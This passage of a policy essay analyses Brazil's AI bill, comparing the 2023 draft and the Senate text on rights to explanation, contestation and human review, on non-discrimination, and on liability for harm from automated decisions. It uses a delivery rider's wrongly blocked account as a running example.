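| Lost opportunities | Hiring software rejects a qualified applicant | Yes |
| Unequal distribution of resources | A bank's software offers smaller loans in poor neighbourhoods | Yes, but each borrower sees only her own loan |
| Negative stereotypes | An image generator draws nearly every criminal as a Black man | No |
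| Lower self-esteem from offensive content | An app keeps showing a teenager insults about her body | Rarely |
| Under-representation of groups | A search for pictures of scientists returns almost no women | No |

A right to an explanation or an appeal is most useful when someone has lost an opportunity, because that person has a specific decision to challenge. It does little about stereotypes, which harm a group without any decision about a particular member. Mulholland (2026), in *A responsabilidade civil por danos em decorrência do desenvolvimento, aplicação e uso*, describes a similar problem with lending software that keeps refusing people of one ethnic origin. Each refusal looks minor and is hard to attribute to discrimination, but together the refusals do serious damage.

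Claudia Lima Marques told the afternoon panel that the law seemed to need collective rights as well as individual ones. Article 6 of the 2023 text allows both kinds of claim, so a consumer association could sue over the bank's whole pattern of lending. Pacheco da Silva did not discuss such lawsuits.

### Explanations that people can use

IP.rec and CEPI FGV Direito SP wanted developers to design AI systems from the start so that their results could be explained. They thought explanations helped people justify decisions, spot bias and notice when a system had treated a coincidence as a cause. Their example was a digital platform that excludes workers without a clear reason.

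A delivery rider might find her app account blocked because the software counted 18 cancelled orders in a month, when the limit was 15. She needs to know both numbers and where she can object. A message that she broke the terms of use wouldn't give her anything specific to dispute, and neither would a long technical description of the software.

IP.rec and CEPI wanted a technically trained person to produce this explanation by examining the system with tools that measure how much each factor influenced the result. Their proposal covered software that only advises a human as well as software that decides alone. Otherwise, the platform could avoid explaining the block to the rider by having an employee click "confirm".

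Fernanda Viégas gave the morning panel an example of what people find usable. Google had an accurate model for predicting air fares, but nobody trusted it. Telling travellers only that it was a good day to buy sounded like a sales pitch. The team then gave them the probability of a price rise, the likely amount and the number of days, which confused and stressed them. Travellers began to use the feature only when Google showed the route's price history and where today's fare stood in the usual range.

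This supports the submission's preference for explanations suited to their recipient. But unlike a traveller deciding whether to buy a ticket, the rider has to prove somebody wrong, so she may need the dates of all 18 cancellations, even if a simpler message would be easier to read.

### Human review and the power to intervene

IP.rec and CEPI wanted every company to have the means to carry out human review throughout a system's life. The reviewer would examine the data, the measures used to evaluate decisions and how people used the software, as well as the model.

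In the rider's case, a reviewer who looks only at the model finds that it worked correctly, since 18 is more than 15. Checking the data may show that nine of those orders failed because the restaurant had closed, which leaves her well under the limit. The evaluation measure could reveal a wider problem if the company judges the software by how many accounts it blocks, and not by how many of those blocks were justified.

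The submission made review compulsory when a system causes cultural or social problems. This wording is too vague for a law, because almost any dispute about work or discrimination is social. A rule covering decisions that seriously affect someone's income, health or freedom would be easier to apply.

IP.rec and CEPI also wanted the person operating a system to be able to intervene in its decision and qualify it, and they would make this compulsory in high-risk uses such as health care. An employee who can delay the block and call the rider may prevent the loss, while a reviewer can only correct it after she has missed days of work.

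Jamila Venturini told the hearing about research by InternetLab, a São Paulo research centre, on the Brazilian government's emergency aid during the pandemic. An algorithm decided who received the money, with no human review and no administrative appeal. People it refused had to go to court, which overloaded the judges. The researchers found that outdated databases and registration errors were among the reasons people missed out. A reviewer with access to the data could have corrected many of these problems.

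Review costs money. If a platform blocks 2,000 accounts a month and each review takes half an hour, it needs about six full-time employees to review them all. A large platform can afford that more easily than a startup, though a startup would normally have fewer blocks to review.

### What the rider could demand under the bill

The LGPD already lets the rider request a review if software alone blocked her account. It does not guarantee that a person will carry out the review, because President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed that requirement in 2019.

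Senator Pacheco's 2023 text would give her much more. Under Article 8 she could ask for a free explanation in language she can understand, including the main factors behind the decision and the data used. The company would have 15 days to answer and could extend the deadline once. She could then correct the false cancellations and contest the block under Article 9, and request human review under Article 10. If the company proved that human review was impossible, it would still have to reconsider the decision in another effective way.

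The Senate kept these rights but reserved three of them for people affected by high-risk systems:

| Right | 2023 text | Text the Senate passed |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the use of AI | Everyone affected (Article 7) | Everyone affected (Article 5) |
| Explanation | Everyone affected (Article 8) | High risk only (Articles 6 and 7) |
| Contestation | Decisions with relevant legal effects or a significant impact (Article 9) | High risk only (Article 6) |
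| Human review | The same decisions as for contestation (Article 10) | High risk only (Article 6) |
| Non-discrimination | Everyone affected (Article 12) | Everyone affected (Article 5) |

The rider would probably keep all five, because both texts list the management of workers as high-risk. The platform could still argue that its software only detects fraud and doesn't manage anyone. That argument would help it little under the 2023 text, since losing the account she relies on for income is clearly a significant impact. Under the Senate text, the argument could deprive her of the explanation, the appeal and the human reviewer.

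Other people would lose more. Someone who sells cakes through a social network may lose most of her customers if the network's software stops recommending her posts. The Senate took such systems off the high-risk list, so she would have to rely on the LGPD, which covers only fully automated decisions. The 2023 rule was better on this point because it applied according to the decision's effect on the person, whatever the system's risk class.

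There is a case for the Senate's choice, provided the high-risk list contains the systems that actually harm people. At a 2025 hearing summarised by the Câmara dos Deputados, a speaker who presented the AI work of Serpro, a state technology company, described high-risk systems as those that need a human decision to guarantee rights. If that is right, it makes sense to concentrate reviewers on those systems.

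Deputies are considering a separate bill for consumers. The Chamber's science and technology committee approved it in June 2026, with a right to human review of automated decisions, deletion of data and audits against discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). The bill might help the cake seller's customers more than the cake seller herself, and to use it the rider would first have to persuade a court that she is the platform's consumer.

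### Discrimination and affirmative action

A rule against discrimination can also block attempts to reduce inequality. Suppose the platform reserves half the places in a paid training course for Black women, who are under-represented among its better-paid staff, and uses software to select them. A strict ban on treating people differently by race would prohibit this. The joint submission therefore proposed that the law allow positive discrimination.

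Article 12 of the 2023 text would probably allow the course. It prohibits direct and indirect discrimination, including through criteria that look neutral, but permits different treatment for demonstrated, reasonable and legitimate reasons. Article 5 of the Senate's text prohibits unlawful or abusive discrimination, so it could also allow lawful affirmative action. Brazil's Supreme Court upheld racial quotas at a public university in 2012, so a court would have a precedent.

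Neither article gives IP.rec and CEPI everything they wanted. They also asked for continuous checks of the data, the model and even the company's business model, because bias can enter through any of them. For instance, if the platform pays more for night deliveries, mothers who can't work at night will earn less, however carefully the platform tests the software.

### Who should pay for the harm?

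The rider may win her account back and still have lost a month's income, say R$6,000. Whether she recovers it depends partly on the type of liability:

- **Fault-based liability:** she must prove that the company was careless, for example because it ignored complaints about false cancellations, and that this caused her loss.
- **Presumed fault:** the company must pay unless it proves that it was careful.
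- **Strict liability:** the company must pay if its system caused the loss, even if it was careful.

IP.rec and CEPI rejected fault-based liability for AI in all circumstances. They gave little explanation beyond the characteristics of the technology, but they also wanted liability rules to make companies reduce every kind of risk, including less predictable risks. Fault-based rules do this poorly because a court will rarely find a company careless for missing a danger nobody expected.

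They accepted one possible exception to the Consumer Protection Code's strict liability, for test versions that companies develop in a regulatory sandbox. This fits badly with their general position, since test versions can also harm people.

Pacheco da Silva did not choose between the regimes. His proposal to reduce a developer's liability for documented care seems to favour fault-based liability, where care matters most. But the proposal is compatible with leaving the choice open if documented care reduces what a company owes without excusing it completely. For example, a careful company could pay a smaller fine or, when several companies are liable, a smaller share of the compensation.

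Reducing the rider's own compensation would be harder to justify, because she lost R$6,000 no matter how many tests the company ran. Article 944 of the Civil Code lets judges reduce compensation that is far out of proportion to the fault, but Brazilian lawyers disagree about whether this applies to strict liability. If Pacheco da Silva meant that a careful company should pay nothing, his proposal contradicts the submission. A search for his name found no later remarks on rights or liability that would clarify whether he meant this.

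### How liability changed in the bill

The jurists followed the submission's preference only for higher-risk systems. Under Article 27 of the 2023 text, providers and operators are strictly liable for harm from excessive-risk and high-risk systems, each according to its part in the damage. For all other systems, the text presumes fault. IP.rec and CEPI would have objected to that presumption, because a company can still avoid liability by proving it took care. Pacheco da Silva's record would be most valuable in these cases.

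The Senate replaced this scheme. Under Articles 35 and 36, the Consumer Protection Code governs consumer cases and the Civil Code governs most others. To decide which type of liability applies in a Civil Code case, a judge must consider how autonomous the system is, its level of risk and who the parties are. The rider, who probably isn't a consumer, could therefore face a long argument about which rules apply before the court considers her cancellations.

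Under Article 37, the judge must reverse the burden of proof if the victim is in a much weaker position than the company, or if the way the system works makes proof excessively difficult. In practice this could come close to presumed fault. Victims lose most in high-risk cases, where a company that would have had to pay under the 2023 text might now avoid liability by proving that it was careful.

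Mulholland, who teaches civil law at PUC-Rio, calls the change a setback. She argues that the jurists' rules would have pushed companies to assess risks and document decisions before anyone was hurt, while the Senate's version leaves judges to invent standards case by case. She also thinks the change serves companies that oppose stricter liability.

Her argument about uncertainty is convincing, but she overstates the loss of prevention. The Senate text still requires impact assessments and governance measures for high-risk systems, and regulators can punish companies that ignore them. Her comparison with the European Union's AI Act is also weak on this point, because that law uses risk levels to set companies' duties and does not specify who compensates victims.

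Other civil lawyers trust the existing rules more. Mulholland cites Gustavo Tepedino and Rodrigo da Guia Silva, who argued in 2019 that new technology doesn't always need new legal solutions, because judges can usually interpret existing law in light of its values. This avoids writing rules for technology that may soon change, but the first victims have to pay for the lawsuits that settle the law.

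The Senate text is stricter on sandboxes than the submission. Article 38 keeps companies liable for harm they cause during testing, which Mulholland considers one of the text's improvements.

No draft on liability by Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the Chamber's rapporteur, is known, so the Senate's articles remain the latest wording available.

### Small firms that only use a tool

A small company can illustrate the business objection to strict liability. Suppose a courier company with 12 riders buys its blocking software from a large supplier. The company can't inspect the model and didn't choose the training data, but under the 2023 text it would still be an operator of a high-risk system, strictly liable for its part in any damage. Its owner might decide the software isn't worth the risk and go back to checking cancellations by hand.

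The 2023 text limits the danger by dividing liability. If a court finds that the courier company caused a quarter of the damage by ignoring the rider's complaint, the company owes R$1,500 and the supplier owes R$4,500. But the text gives no method for calculating these shares, and an expert report could cost more than the claim.

Supporters of stronger protection reply that somebody has to bear the loss, and the rider is least able to prevent it. The courier company chose the software and benefits from it, while she may not know the supplier's name. Mulholland warns that people without technical knowledge or money will struggle to sue large technology companies under the Senate text.

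Using someone else's tool is not a complete defence under current law either. Mulholland describes a case in which a professional announcer alleged that an advertisement had used his voice without permission. The defendant, a shopping centre's retailers' association, said a Microsoft tool had generated the voice, and won at first. In October 2024 a São Paulo appeal court overturned that judgment and ordered experts to compare the voices. It held that using a commercial AI tool did not remove the user's duty of care.

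A fair compromise would let the rider claim from the courier company, which could then recover the supplier's share. The law would also have to stop large suppliers from using contracts to pass all liability to small customers, since a firm with 12 riders can't negotiate much with them. Marques asked at the hearing how the law would distinguish large companies from small ones. She suggested treating a business as a supplier if it puts its own brand on a system or substantially changes it, so the courier company wouldn't count as one.

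Both sides say they want predictable rules. In May 2026, Jornal Empresas e Negócios carried a warning that the bill could undermine the predictability it promises if the Chamber left it unchanged. Mulholland makes much the same complaint about liability from the victims' side. An insurer could price the courier company's risk more easily under a fixed rule, even a strict one, than under a rule that a judge chooses after the harm.
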